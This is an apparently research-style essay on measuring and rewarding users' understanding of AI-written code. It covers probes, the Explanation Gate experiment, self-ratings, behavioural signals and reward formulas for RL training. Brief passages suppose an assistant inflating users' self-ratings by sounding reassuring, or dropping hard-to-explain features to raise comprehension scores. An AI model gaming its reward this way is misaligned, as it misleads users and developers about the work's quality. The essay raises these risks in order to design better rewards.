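A designer could check the judge by keeping a sample of explanations, with users' permission, and having two people grade them independently. If the judge agrees with each person about as well as the two people agree with each other, it is good enough to replace one of them. Specific criteria should help. For the shop's script, the judge could give one point for saying that the records are in date order and another for saying that later addresses replace earlier ones. The designer should also look for consistent errors, such as higher grades for longer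 or more fluent answers, because averaging over many conversations will not cancel them out.

### Surprise tests and delayed tests

A user's score may depend on whether they knew a test was coming. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 participants, on handing part of a mental task to a tool. Using the tool improved people's immediate performance, but they remembered less in an unexpected test. This loss almost disappeared when people were required to use the tool and knew about the test.

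Comparing results across studies is risky because only some participants knew they would be tested. Balepur and colleagues and Oertel and colleagues tested participants without warning, whereas Sarne and colleagues told students about the test in advance. A surprise test measures what people pick up while they are just trying to complete a task, whereas an announced test measures what they can learn when they have a reason to.

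A probe used repeatedly as a reward can surprise each user only once. After answering questions at the end of one conversation, users will expect them in the next and may read the artifact more carefully. That would be good for the users, but the assistant would get credit for their extra effort. Designers can at least give the same warning to everyone whose scores they compare. They could also test a small random share of conversations, so that users know a probe is possible but have little reason to prepare for one. Neither precaution recreates ordinary use exactly.

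The timing of the test raises a similar problem. A probe at the end of the conversation tests users while the details are fresh, but somebody may not delete the sort from the shop's script until months later. By then the owner may have forgotten how the script works, or may understand it better from using it every week. An immediate score could be too high or too low.

Waiting months for each reward is impractical during training, but a designer could retest some users after a month, ideally by asking them to make a small repair. If the same assistants' users do best on both tests, the immediate probe is an adequate substitute for the later one. Otherwise, it may mostly be measuring short-term memory.

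### How much one score can tell

Even a perfectly valid probe gives an imprecise score if it has only a few questions. Suppose a user has a probability *p* of answering any given question correctly, and each answer is independent of the others. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of one answer is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging 12 answers divides the variance by 12, and the standard error, the typical size of the random error in the score, is the square root of the result:

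$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{12}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{12}} \approx 0.13 \quad \text{when } p = 0.7$$

A user who could answer 70% of all possible questions will usually score between 57% and 83%, but about one time in 20 the score will be off by more than 26 points.

In the web-game experiment, agent users averaged about 67% across the four question types and chatbot users about 84%, a gap of 17.5 percentage points. That is only slightly larger than the standard error of one person's score. If one user's true level is 67% and another's is 84%, the weaker user will score at least as well as the stronger one about 22% of the time. A single score is therefore weak evidence of whether a user came out of a conversation with a good understanding.

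Averaging over conversations solves much of the problem. The next table applies the same formula to two assistants, using *p* = 0.7 for both:

| Conversations per assistant | Standard error of each average | Standard error of the difference | A gap of 0.175, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.132 | 0.187 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.066 | 0.094 | 1.9 |
| 27 | 0.025 | 0.036 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 9.4 |

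With one conversation each, the gap is smaller than the noise, but it would be very unlikely to arise by chance with 27 each, the number of students in each group of the web-game experiment. Averaging also helped slightly in Sarne and colleagues' results, where the correlation with students' grades was 0.42 for one examination score and 0.47 for the average of two.

These figures are somewhat optimistic. The formula leaves out variation in how much users understand, and the answers may not be independent. Balepur and colleagues asked two questions about each of three snippets, and a student who didn't understand a snippet would probably get both wrong. Twelve questions may therefore provide only as much information as nine or ten independent ones.

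Training averages over thousands of conversations, so random errors in the scores should mostly increase the number of conversations it needs without pushing it in the wrong direction. Decisions about an individual user would remain unreliable. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so to halve it, the designer would have to ask each user 48 questions instead of 12.

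## What probes cost users, and cheaper signals

A longer probe gives a more accurate score but uses time that the assistant would otherwise save. Someone who got a script in two minutes may not want to spend five more answering questions about it. The best evidence on whether that time is well spent comes from an experiment in which people had to pass a test, which is more demanding than a probe, before they could use the assistant's code.

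### The Explanation Gate

Sankaranarayanan recruited 78 novices in the United States, mostly undergraduates and the rest recent coding bootcamp graduates. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the framework they had to use. They had 90 minutes to build a web app in which students pick courses and get a warning if two clash. Sankaranarayanan randomly assigned 26 people to work without AI and 26 to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, inserting its code with one click. The other 26 had the same assistant but also had to get past an "Explanation Gate".

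Whenever participants in this last group tried to insert AI-written code, a box appeared where they had to explain the code's causal logic and how it handled state updates, meaning changes to the data the app keeps while it runs. A second language model, GPT-4o, graded the explanation from 1 to 5. Participants needed a 3, which required explaining why the code worked as well as what it did. Those who scored lower got two or three guiding questions and had to try again.

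After the building phase, the experimenter switched off the AI, planted a bug in each participant's app, and gave them 30 minutes to repair it.

| | No AI | AI, no gate | AI with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the app on 12 tests | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Average time to build it | 88.4 min | 48.2 min | 64.6 min |
| Repaired the bug without AI | 18 of 26 (69.2%) | 6 of 26 (23.1%) | 16 of 26 (61.5%) |

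The gate users' apps scored only 3.3 points lower than those of people who used the AI freely. That difference could easily be chance, although the data are also compatible with the gate lowering the score by up to about eight points. Building took 16.4 minutes longer with the gate, but was still much faster than working without AI. The gate group did much better on repairs. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 14 to 63 percentage points, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

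Participants met an average of 6.6 gates and needed 2.4 attempts to pass each one. Most of the rejected explanations just repeated the prompt or variable names. The typical participant spent 14.2 minutes on the gates, or roughly two minutes on each. In a survey afterwards, 72% of the group said they had at first found the gate annoying or an obstacle. But of those who repaired the bug, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look.

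That last figure favours the gate, but it also suggests a problem with the experiment. The gate's questions were always about state updates, and the bug was in a state update. In a working app, `await` makes the program wait for the server to confirm an enrolment before adding the course to the student's list. Sankaranarayanan deleted `await`, along with the code that undoes a failed enrolment, so courses appeared on the list and then vanished when the student refreshed the page. In the grading guide's example of an explanation that just passes, `await` is described as making the app wait for confirmation before it updates the list. Participants who gave that explanation had in effect described the bug before Sankaranarayanan planted it.

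The experiment therefore shows that explaining a mechanism helps people repair it, but not that they understood the rest of the app any better. A bug in the code that detects clashing courses would have been a fairer test of that broader understanding.

The extra time or the hints, rather than the explaining, may have helped gate users. They spent an average of 36.3 minutes writing code, reading it or answering the gate, compared with 18.5 minutes of writing and reading for people who used the AI freely. They might have learned as much by spending the extra time reading. They also got hints from a second model, which were a form of teaching. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the delay may have contributed independently of the explanations. Separating these effects would require one group that had to wait and read for the same length of time without explaining anything, and another that got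 the hints without having to answer.

A gate also differs from a comprehension probe because it interrupts the work to change what the user understands, while a probe comes afterward and mainly measures that understanding. Answering a probe may teach people a little, because recalling something tends to help them remember it, but a few questions at the end are unlikely to raise the repair rate from 23% to 62%. Probes mainly benefit later users, if developers use the results to train a better assistant.

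### When sixteen minutes are worth spending

Whether a gate is worthwhile for the person who has to pass it depends on what happens later. Let *p* be the chance that the user will one day have to repair the program without AI, and *L* the cost, in minutes, of failing to do so. If the gate raises the repair rate by 38.4 percentage points and takes 16.4 minutes, it saves time on average when

$$0.384 \times p \times L > 16.4, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \times L > 42.7 \text{ minutes}$$

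| Chance of having to repair the program alone | The gate pays off if a failed repair costs more than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 43 minutes |
| 50% | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| 10% | 7 hours |
| 2% | 36 hours |

An engineer on call for a payment service could easily pass this threshold, because an outage at night might cost the company far more than a day's work. The shop owner with the address script probably would not, because if the script fails, the owner can usually ask the assistant again or pay somebody for an hour or two. As assistants get better at repairing their own code, *p* falls, and the gate is worthwhile for fewer people.

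The 43-minute threshold is a rough estimate, since the confidence interval for the repair rates gives a range from 26 minutes to two hours. The repair task also came straight after the building phase. If half the advantage had faded by the time something broke, the threshold would double to about 85 minutes. The participants were novices, and Sankaranarayanan notes that for experienced developers the gate might only be extra work.

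The formula covers only repairs, so it leaves out the benefit of noticing a wrong result before it does harm. It also leaves out users' annoyance, which matters commercially because people who dislike a gate can switch to an assistant without one.

One student in Ahmad's study described rewriting AI code and making sure they understood it before using it. Ahmad concludes that students who did this never built up comprehension debt, but the evidence is their own accounts, and nobody tested them on the code.

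### Probing a few conversations

Probes are shorter than the gate, but they still take users' time. Oertel and colleagues' participants took about two and a half minutes to search one short AI-assisted method for faults. Qiao and colleagues allowed ten minutes for eight questions about a codebase, and Balepur and colleagues allowed 20 minutes for their extension task. Writing questions about a user's own program can take another one or two minutes, according to a warning in Balepur and colleagues' interface.

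However, training doesn't require a probe after every conversation. If the designer picks 2% of conversations at random and gives those users a five-minute probe, the average burden is

$$0.02 \times 300 \text{ seconds} = 6 \text{ seconds per conversation}$$

Over 10,000 conversations, this means 200 probes and about 17 hours of users' time, compared with 833 hours if everyone answered. With 12 questions per probe, the random error in the average score would be about one percentage point, or somewhat more because users differ in how much they understand. That is accurate enough to compare two versions of an assistant.

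The average doesn't show that a few people bear the whole burden. Someone who has ten conversations a day may tolerate five minutes of questions about once a week, but someone who gets a probe in their first conversation may decide not to come back.

Some users will refuse to answer probes, and their refusals can distort the results. Suppose half of an assistant's users understand their artifact well and would score 80%, and the other half would score 40%, so the true average is 60%. If everyone in the stronger half answers but half of the weaker users decline, the measured average is 67%. Now suppose a second assistant's users understand just as much, but its conversations are so tiring that four in five of the weaker users decline. Its measured average is 73%, so it appears better than the first assistant because it tired out more of the users who would have lowered its score.

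Running more probes would not help, because the same kind of people would keep refusing. Asking for permission before the conversation starts would work better, since users can't yet know how it will go. The designer can also calculate how much the refusals might matter. A quarter of the first assistant's users declined, so the average for all users could be anywhere from 50%, if those who declined would all have scored zero, to 75%, if they would all have scored 100%. That range is too wide to be much use, so the designer might offer a few of the users who declined money to answer, and see how they differ from the rest.

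People who take part may be unusual in other ways. In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, 13 of the 15 students had a grade average of at least 3.7 out of 4. Others may agree to a probe and then click through it without paying attention. Balepur and colleagues dropped five of their 59 students for failing attention checks, even though all were earning course credit.

### Asking users whether they understand

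A much quicker method is to ask users to rate their own understanding from 1 to 5. This takes a few seconds, so it could follow every conversation.

The ratings predict performance better than one might expect. In the web-game experiment, students rated their understanding of their code before answering comprehension questions about it. Each extra point on the rating scale went with a score about 12 percentage points higher, and the ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. Their ratings of how easily they could extend the code accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how well they later extended it.

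But Balepur and colleagues calculated these figures across both groups combined. Agent users rated their understanding lower and also scored lower, so the relationship may be partly due to students knowing which tool they had used. A reward has to distinguish between users of the same assistant, and the ratings may be less informative for that purpose.

Oertel and colleagues' results suggest why. Their participants rated their understanding of each program before searching it for faults. Each additional point was associated with about 20% less time per fault, although the confidence interval runs from 1% to 35%. But 18 of the 33 participants who gave ratings rated their handwritten and LLM-assisted code the same, and 17 of the 33 gave their LLM-assisted code the maximum rating of 5. When half the users give the top rating, a designer can't tell from the ratings which of them understand their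 program best.

In interviews after the search, all participants agreed that they generally understand AI-generated code less well than their own. People may know this and still overlook it when they rate a particular program, perhaps because it has just passed its tests.

People are not especially good at rating the difficulty of code either, though that is a different task. Arvan, Chaparro and colleagues found that students' ratings of how understandable a method was agreed only weakly with the engineers' ranking.

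Self-ratings are therefore most useful as a warning. A user who gives a 2 after a long conversation probably has a problem, but a 5 is weak evidence that the user understood. An assistant could also easily inflate the ratings just by sounding reassuring.

### What users do while they work

The assistant's software already records much of what users do, such as what they ask for and how they accept changes, so using these records would take none of the user's time. Balepur and colleagues classified the agent users' 152 prompts and the ways these users reviewed the agent's changes. Many students appear in several rows of this table because they worked in more than one way.

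| What the agent user did | Students | Their average comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | | |
| Turned the requirements into technical instructions | 9 | 74.3% |
| Asked the agent to fix one problem after another | 5 | 69.2% |
| Copied the requirements | 25 | 65.4% |
| Asked for an explanation of the code | 6 | 63.5% |
| **Reviews** | | |
| Accepted changes file by file | 7 | 77.7% |
| Accepted all changes with one click | 20 | 66.4% |
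| Edited the changes by hand or rejected them | 15 | 66.1% |
| Sent another prompt, which accepted the changes automatically | 6 | 61.5% |

Students who wrote technical prompts or reviewed each file did best. These habits may have improved their understanding, or better programmers may have been more likely to work this way. Students who reviewed each file scored 71% on the background quiz, compared with 60% for those who let changes through automatically. The pattern remained when Balepur and colleagues controlled for quiz scores, but they treat all of these results as exploratory because there were only 27 agent users.

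The row about explanations is surprising because students who asked the agent to explain the code had the lowest scores of any prompting group. The opposite happened in Sankaranarayanan's experiment. Among people who used the AI freely, the six who later repaired the bug had sent an average of 4.2 prompts asking for explanations, compared with 0.4 for the 20 who failed. Asking for an explanation might reflect curiosity in one setting and confusion in another. The web-game result also rests on only about seven prompts. The two experiments would lead a designer to opposite conclusions about whether to reward or penalise requests for explanations.

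Qiao and colleagues found a more promising signal in recordings of 15 students using Copilot, whom they split at the median comprehension score. The higher-scoring half went back to look at code after writing it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the others. Part of this difference is because the higher-scoring half switched between activities more often. A fairer comparison is how often students looked at code immediately after writing some, which was still about twice as often in the higher-scoring half (41% of the time, compared with 20%).

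The students with lower scores spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the students with higher scores. In this small group, more reading time was associated with less understanding, so time spent reading the assistant's output is not a sign that the user understands it.

Oertel and colleagues tried two other measures that a program could calculate from the chat and the final code: the share of the final program that came directly from the LLM, and the share of words in the prompts that participants had copied from the task description. Participants with higher values on either measure took longer to find faults. So did participants who rated themselves as more skilled at using LLMs, and each extra point on that five-point scale was associated with about 35% more time per fault.

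Counting how often people test their code looks less useful. Oertel and colleagues found that participants understood their code better when they wrote it by hand than when they worked with an LLM, but found no obvious difference in testing. Of the 35 participants, 25 ran the test suite when working by hand and 27 when working with the LLM.

The records also have to distinguish between users checking the work themselves and asking the assistant to check it. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, recorded ten experienced developers using a Copilot agent on an unfamiliar application, then had them explain their solutions. They sorted the developers into four types by test results and quality of explanation. The types that most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time testing it themselves. Test results and explanations agreed for eight of the ten developers,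 but one passed most of the tests and couldn't explain the solution, while another passed few and explained it well. With ten people, the study only illustrates what can happen.

These behavioural findings are all correlations. No study randomly assigned some people to go back and inspect their code, for example, and then measured whether they understood it better. The gate experiment did randomly require some people to explain, but it combined this with extra time and hints, so its effect can't be attributed to explaining alone. Behaviour may still help predict how well users understand, but there is little reason yet to think that pushing them into the same behaviour would improve their comprehension.

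### Shorter code and fewer comments

A designer could measure how readable the code is instead of observing the user. In the web-game experiment, agent users with shorter JavaScript files understood their code better, as did those with a smaller proportion of comments.

The finding about length makes sense because a shorter program contains less to understand. But length also depends on what the user asked for. One student's agent added board styling that the task didn't require, and a student who requested many features would also get a longer file. These too are correlations within a group of 27, and Balepur and colleagues tested each measure in a separate analysis.

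The finding about comments is harder to accept at face value. Two students said comments had made their code easier to extend. Agents may comment most heavily on complicated code, in which case the problem would be the complexity rather than the comments. Rewarding an assistant for leaving out comments could then make its code harder to follow.

A readability measure, like any other check of the artifact, would give the two shop owners the same score. Short, clear code is worth rewarding for its own sake, but it should count as a quality of the artifact, not as evidence that the user understands it.

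### Predicting comprehension from sampled probes

None of these signals is good enough to replace a probe, but together they might predict a user's probe score. The designer could give a probe to a random 2% of users and train a model to predict their scores from everything the software recorded, including self-ratings, prompts and how users reviewed changes. The model could then estimate scores for the other 98%.

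The sampled probes would also reveal the model's errors. Suppose the model predicts an average comprehension score of 74% across 10,000 conversations. For the 200 conversations with a probe, it predicts an average of 73%, but the users average 66%. Its predictions are seven points too high, so the corrected average for all 10,000 is 67%.

Even a model that accounted for only a third of the variation in probe scores, as the self-ratings did in the web-game experiment, would make the corrected average from 200 probes about as precise as an uncorrected average from 300. That reduction is useful, but not nearly enough to justify dropping probes. The correction also works only for averages. The prediction for any one conversation could still be badly wrong, which matters if that conversation's reward depends on it.

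The two shop owners' transcripts are identical, so the model would need other data to distinguish them, such as a record of the first owner opening and reading the script. An assistant in a code editor may be able to collect this, but one in a chat window usually has no record of what happens after the user copies the code. The model would also need regular retraining, because the signs of understanding with today's assistant may mean something else once the assistant's behavior changes.

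The closest existing project concerns students, not people who make artifacts. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes models that find "learning moments" in conversations with ChatGPT and score whether the student achieved their aim. Other models track the same student over time. Researchers can compare these scores with exam results and standard tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking. In March 2026, OpenAI and its partners were still checking whether the measurements work, in a study of nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. Even if they do, measurements that predict exam results may not predict whether somebody can repair a script.

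### Learning modes

Companies have also tried to improve users' understanding directly, without measuring it. Anthropic's *Output styles* describes two optional settings for Claude Code, its coding agent. In the Explanatory style, the agent works as usual but adds short notes on why it made some of its choices. The notes appear in the conversation, not in the files, so a colleague who later opens the code won't see them.

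In the Learning style, the agent also leaves some of the code for the user to write. It handles the routine parts itself, but when it reaches a real design decision, it marks a place in the file for the user to add a few lines. It tells the user what already exists, what to write and what to consider, then waits. For the shop's script, it might ask the owner to write the line that decides which address to keep. An owner who can't program would need a different kind of help.

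Anthropic points out that a style is only a set of instructions to the model, and nothing enforces it. Users can also ignore the notes, whereas the Explanation Gate would not let them continue until they gave an acceptable answer.

Existing evidence gives some reason to expect more from the Learning style. In the web-game experiment, students who had to write code themselves understood it better than the agent users, who did badly on the questions even though they received a summary of each change. But the students who wrote code wrote most of their program, and nobody knows whether writing a few important lines has a similar effect.

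ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, guides students through a problem step by step and checks their understanding along the way. It too relies on written instructions to the model, but OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* says the company plans to train the behaviour into its main models once it knows what works.

OpenAI tested study mode in a randomised trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some had access to study mode, while others used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, without AI summaries. Not all the students with access used study mode equally, so OpenAI compared everyone who had access with everyone who didn't, to avoid crediting study mode for the diligence of the students who used it most. Those with access scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience, there was no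 clear difference, and technical problems had reduced some students' time with study mode.

This is encouraging for students, but the trial compared study mode with no AI, so it can't show whether study mode teaches more than ordinary ChatGPT does. It also measured what students had learned for an exam, not whether they understood something the assistant had made for them. Anthropic's description of Claude Code's Explanatory and Learning styles includes no test results on whether they improve users' understanding.

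Such an evaluation would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly assign people to the default, Explanatory or Learning style, have them build the same program, and give everyone the same probe and repair task. The bug should be in a part of the program that neither the notes nor the user's own lines had covered, so that the result would not depend on whether the assistant had pointed there.

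## Formulas for adding comprehension to the reward

A designer who scores comprehension in each conversation must still decide how much weight to give it relative to the quality of the artifact. The artifact score *s* and the probe score *c* both range from 0 to 1. Three hypothetical practice conversations about the shop owner's script illustrate the trade-off. In conversation A, the assistant writes a script that passes every test, but it explains little to the owner, who gets 60% on the probe (*s* = 1.0, *c* = 0.60). In B, the assistant explains each step as it works, but the script fails one test in ten, and the owner gets 85% (*s* = 0.9, *c* = 0.85). In C, the assistant writes a much simpler script that fails half the tests, and the owner understands nearly all of it (*s* = 0.5, *c* = 0.95).

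*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, finds that developers usually combine several end-of-task scores in a weighted sum or make the reward depend on meeting a condition. Both methods could include comprehension, as could a product or a minimum average, but these uses are design options rather than published systems. Balepur and colleagues propose training agents for both task completion and understanding, but leave that training to future work.

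### Four rules

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact only: *s* | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | A, B, C |
| Weighted sum: *s* + 0.5*c* | 1.30 | 1.325 | 0.975 | B, A, C |
| Product: *sc* | 0.60 | 0.765 | 0.475 | B, A, C |
| Threshold: *s* if *c* is at least 0.7, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | B, C, A |
| Highest average *s* with an average *c* of at least 0.75 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.88 | A and B tie, then C |

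#### Weighted sum

The weighted sum *s* + *wc* assumes a fixed exchange rate between the artifact and comprehension. B beats A when

$$0.9 + 0.85w > 1.0 + 0.60w, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad w > 0.4$$

When the weight on comprehension is below 0.4, A beats B because the 10 points of artifact quality that B loses outweigh the 25 points of comprehension it gains. Above about 1.43, C also beats A, and above 4, C ranks first even though its script fails half the tests.

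An assistant could arrive at C by leaving out whatever is hard to explain. If the script has no rule for blank addresses, the owner has one less thing to understand, but some customers end up with no address. To prevent this, a designer can count comprehension only when the artifact is good enough, such as when *s* is at least 0.9. C's reward is then 0.5, regardless of the weight.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of condition on a model trained to solve mathematics problems correctly and briefly. The model learned brevity first, which hurt correctness, and cutting the weight on brevity by a quarter or a half made little difference. They then rewarded brevity only when the answer was correct. With their own training method, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Comprehension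 may be harder to raise than brevity, but the result shows that giving a secondary goal less weight doesn't reliably protect the more important one.

One experiment has used a weighted sum that includes what people learn. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system to choose what help to give people who were picking exercises for fictitious clients. It could give no help, an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation on request. The reward was

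$$r = (1-\lambda)p + \lambda d$$

where *p* is whether the person's current answer was correct and *d* is whether they later answered a test question correctly without help. Versions trained for accuracy (λ = 0) reliably improved people's accuracy in two experiments with 316 and 964 participants. Versions trained for learning (λ = 1) taught people more than the accuracy versions did only in the smaller experiment, and only among people with less inclination towards effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues partly blame a weak signal and a lack of forms of help that dependably teach. A comprehension term could fail for the same reasons, since a larger weight can't make up for an assistant that has no effective way to explain.

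#### Product

Using the product *sc* as the reward assumes that neither quality is worth much without the other. A script that fails every test gets zero reward even if the owner understands it perfectly, and so does a perfect script that the owner can't explain at all. Between these extremes, the reward depends on the proportional change in each score. Going from A to B cuts the artifact score by 10% but raises comprehension by 42%, so B gets a clearly higher reward.

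The product avoids choosing a weight, but it fixes the trade-off in advance. It also protects the artifact less than it seems to. C loses to A here, but a version of C that passed 65% of its tests would earn about 0.62 and beat A's 0.60. The product is also a poor choice for a throwaway script, because it has no setting that turns comprehension off.

#### Threshold

A threshold treats the artifact as worthless to this user below some level of understanding, and treats any understanding above that level as adding nothing. That might suit a contributor who has to explain a change to a reviewer. For the shop owner, it oddly ranks the script that fails half its tests above the one that passes them all.

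The main danger is that the assistant may never start learning. If every owner in a group scores between 20% and 60%, every reward is zero, so the assistant gets no credit for the explanation that brought one owner to 60%.

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) found that training with a hard condition lowered a model's score in a driving simulation. Their benchmark multiplies a driving score by several pass-or-fail terms, so one collision reduces the whole score to zero. Training directly on that score lowered the model's result on ordinary scenes from 0.651 to 0.612. When they instead treated the safety rules as targets with adjustable penalties, the model reached 0.774.

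A gentler version subtracts a penalty in proportion to the shortfall, such as

$$s - 2\max(0,\ 0.7 - c)$$

The rewards are then 0.8 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.5 for C. An explanation that raises an owner's comprehension from 30% to 50% increases the reward by 0.4, even though 50% is still below the threshold.

Evidence from limits on agents' resource use suggests that the choice between fixed and gradual penalties depends on the aim. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) compared eleven training objectives for agents with a limited number of words, steps or calls to other software. A fixed negative reward for exceeding the limit generally produced the best compliance. A penalty that grew smoothly with the excess most often produced the most tasks completed within the limit, and no objective was best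 on every measure. But software can count an agent's steps exactly, whereas a comprehension probe may misjudge whether a user has met the threshold.

#### Minimum average

The last option is to maximize artifact quality while keeping average comprehension above a set level, here 0.75. It assumes that the designer cares about users as a whole and can accept low comprehension scores in some conversations if higher scores in others make up for them.

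This rule has no fixed reward for a single conversation. A common way to apply it is to use *s* + λ*c* as the reward and adjust λ during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(0.75 - \bar{c})\bigr)$$

Here *c̄* is the average probe score in the latest batch of conversations, and η controls the size of each adjustment. Suppose λ starts at zero, η is 1, and the assistant always behaves as in A. Average comprehension is 0.60, so λ rises by 0.15 after each batch, reaching 0.45 after the third. Conversations like B now receive a higher reward than those like A. As the assistant shifts towards B, average comprehension passes 0.75 and λ starts to fall.

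If these three kinds of conversation were the only ones possible, λ would settle around 0.4, where A and B tie. The best mix would be 40% A and 60% B, with an average comprehension of 0.75 and an average artifact score of 0.94. The designer chooses a level of understanding, which is easier than guessing a weight, and training finds the weight that achieves it. If training can't reach that level, λ keeps rising and training gives up more and more artifact quality.

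An average can also hide poor comprehension among the users who most need to understand the work. Owners of simple scripts might score 95% while developers of payment services score 55%, and the average would still be 75%. Lamb and colleagues warn that a pooled budget limit lets an agent exceed tight budgets and compensate by staying under generous ones, so they track each budget separately. A designer could likewise set a minimum comprehension score for each kind of task.

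Girgis and colleagues limit how often a model breaks a rule, which suggests a similar limit for comprehension, where no more than 10% of users may score below 0.7. This limit needs care when the probe is short, because a user who could answer 85% of all possible questions would still score below 0.7 on a 12-question probe about 9% of the time. Chance alone could therefore put nearly 10% of such users below the threshold.

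### From rewards to advantages

GRPO then converts the rewards into group-relative advantages. For a group made up of A, B and C, the weighted sum with *w* = 0.5 has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.195:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage from the artifact alone | +0.76 | +0.38 | −1.13 |
| Advantage from *s* + 0.5*c* | +0.51 | +0.64 | −1.15 |

Adding comprehension puts B ahead of A, but training still reinforces both. The strongest training signal in this group is against C, as it already was with the artifact score alone. If the group contained only A and B, their advantages would be −0.71 and +0.71, and training would push the assistant firmly away from A even though their rewards differ by only 0.025.

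Adding the scores before comparing conversations also discards information. At *w* = 0.4, A and B earn the same reward even though the conversations are very different, so the assistant learns nothing from a group containing only these two. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that any two combinations of scores with the same weighted total get the same advantage.

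Liu and colleagues instead standardise each score within the group and then add the results. This generally worked better than adding first in their experiments on calling software tools, mathematics and coding, and Girgis and colleagues also got better results this way. But the trade-off that a given weight sets between artifact and comprehension then depends on which other conversations are in the group. In a group of A, B and C, B now overtakes A at a weight of about 0.27, while in a group of only A and B it does so at a weight of 1. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) similarly objects that standardising separately is still a hidden form of weighting, and that conflicting goals can still interfere with each other.

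### When noise is larger than the difference

So far, the probe scores have been exact. Suppose that 0.60 and 0.85 are instead the shares of all possible questions that the two owners could answer, and that each owner gets 12 of them. The standard error of the gap between the rewards of A and B, at *w* = 0.5, is

$$0.5\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{12} + \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{12}} \approx 0.09$$

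The gap itself is 0.025, less than a third of that. A would come out ahead of B about 40% of the time.

Since A and B are nearly tied at this weight, confusing them does little harm. The noise matters more when the artifacts are equally good. The gap between the same two owners would then be 0.125, and about one time in eight the owner who understood more would not score higher.

Raising the weight *w* helps only up to a point, because it multiplies the noise as well as the difference in comprehension. The gap between A and B is about 0.86 standard errors at *w* = 1 and can't exceed about 1.4 standard errors at any weight.

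With a threshold, a small error in measuring comprehension can cause a large error in the reward. If the pass mark were 0.7, the owner in A would pass about 23% of the time, and the owner in B would fail about 9% of the time. Each time B's owner failed, the assistant would lose the full 0.9 that it earned for B's script.

Repeated probing reduces the error, but slowly. For the gap between A and B to reach two standard errors, each owner would have to answer 49 probes, or 588 questions. No real user would do that, but a designer can reset a simulated user to the end of the conversation and ask different questions each time. This averages out luck in the choice of questions and in the answers, but it does not correct for a simulator that consistently understands more than a real person would.

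Larger groups provide a steadier average for comparison and more conversations over which errors can cancel out, though they don't make any one conversation's score more accurate. A group of 98 conversations, half like A and half like B, would measure the difference between the two as precisely as probing A and B 49 times each.

Noise is most misleading when the conversations being compared do not really differ. Suppose four conversations produce equally good scripts and leave their users with equal understanding. Without a comprehension probe, all four advantages are zero. A probe adds chance differences to the scores, and dividing by the standard deviation makes these as influential as real ones. Standardising comprehension separately has the same drawback, so separate standardisation may suit an exact measure, such as whether code runs, better than a short quiz.

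A designer could leave out the division, as Lamb and colleagues did for all their agents, so that small differences in reward have small effects. But when Liu and colleagues tried this with their smaller tool-calling model, it never learned the required output format, whereas with ordinary GRPO it got the format right 76% of the time. It may be safer to use longer probes, or to ignore differences in comprehension that are smaller than the likely error.

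### What the user knew beforehand

As a simple model of how prior knowledge affects the reward, let the score for conversation *i* be *c<sub>i</sub>* = *K* + *L<sub>i</sub>*, where *K* comes from the user's prior knowledge and *L<sub>i</sub>* from the conversation. In the training set-up that Zeng and colleagues use, every conversation in a group has the same task and the same simulated user, so *K* is the same throughout. Subtracting the group's average removes it:

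$$c_i - \bar{c} = (K + L_i) - (K + \bar{L}) = L_i - \bar{L}$$

If the simulated owner knew enough to score five points higher in all three conversations, each weighted sum would rise by 0.025, and the advantages would stay the same.

Prior knowledge doesn't cancel under the other rules. With a product, those five points add 0.05 to A's reward but 0.025 to C's, because the artifact score multiplies them. With a threshold, a knowledgeable user may pass no matter what the assistant does. With a minimum average, a group of expert users could meet the requirement before the assistant explains anything. Even for the weighted sum, the model is approximate, since experts may follow an explanation more easily than novices or have less left to learn.

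Real users create a bigger problem, because one person can't have the same conversation three times without remembering the earlier ones, so each conversation needs a different user. Suppose A's user is a programmer and B's is a novice, and the programmer's extra knowledge adds 20 points to the probe score. A's comprehension score is now 0.80 and its reward at *w* = 0.5 is 1.40, higher than B's 1.325. The assistant is rewarded for knowledge the programmer already had. Even with random assignment, prior knowledge adds noise to every individual reward.

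The reward can be based on the user's final comprehension or on how much it improved during the conversation. If one user goes from 80% to 85% and another from 20% to 60%, the first understands more at the end, but the second learned much more. Final comprehension is the better measure when other people depend on the result, because customers who are charged twice by faulty code don't benefit from how much its developer learned. Gain is a better measure of what the assistant contributed.

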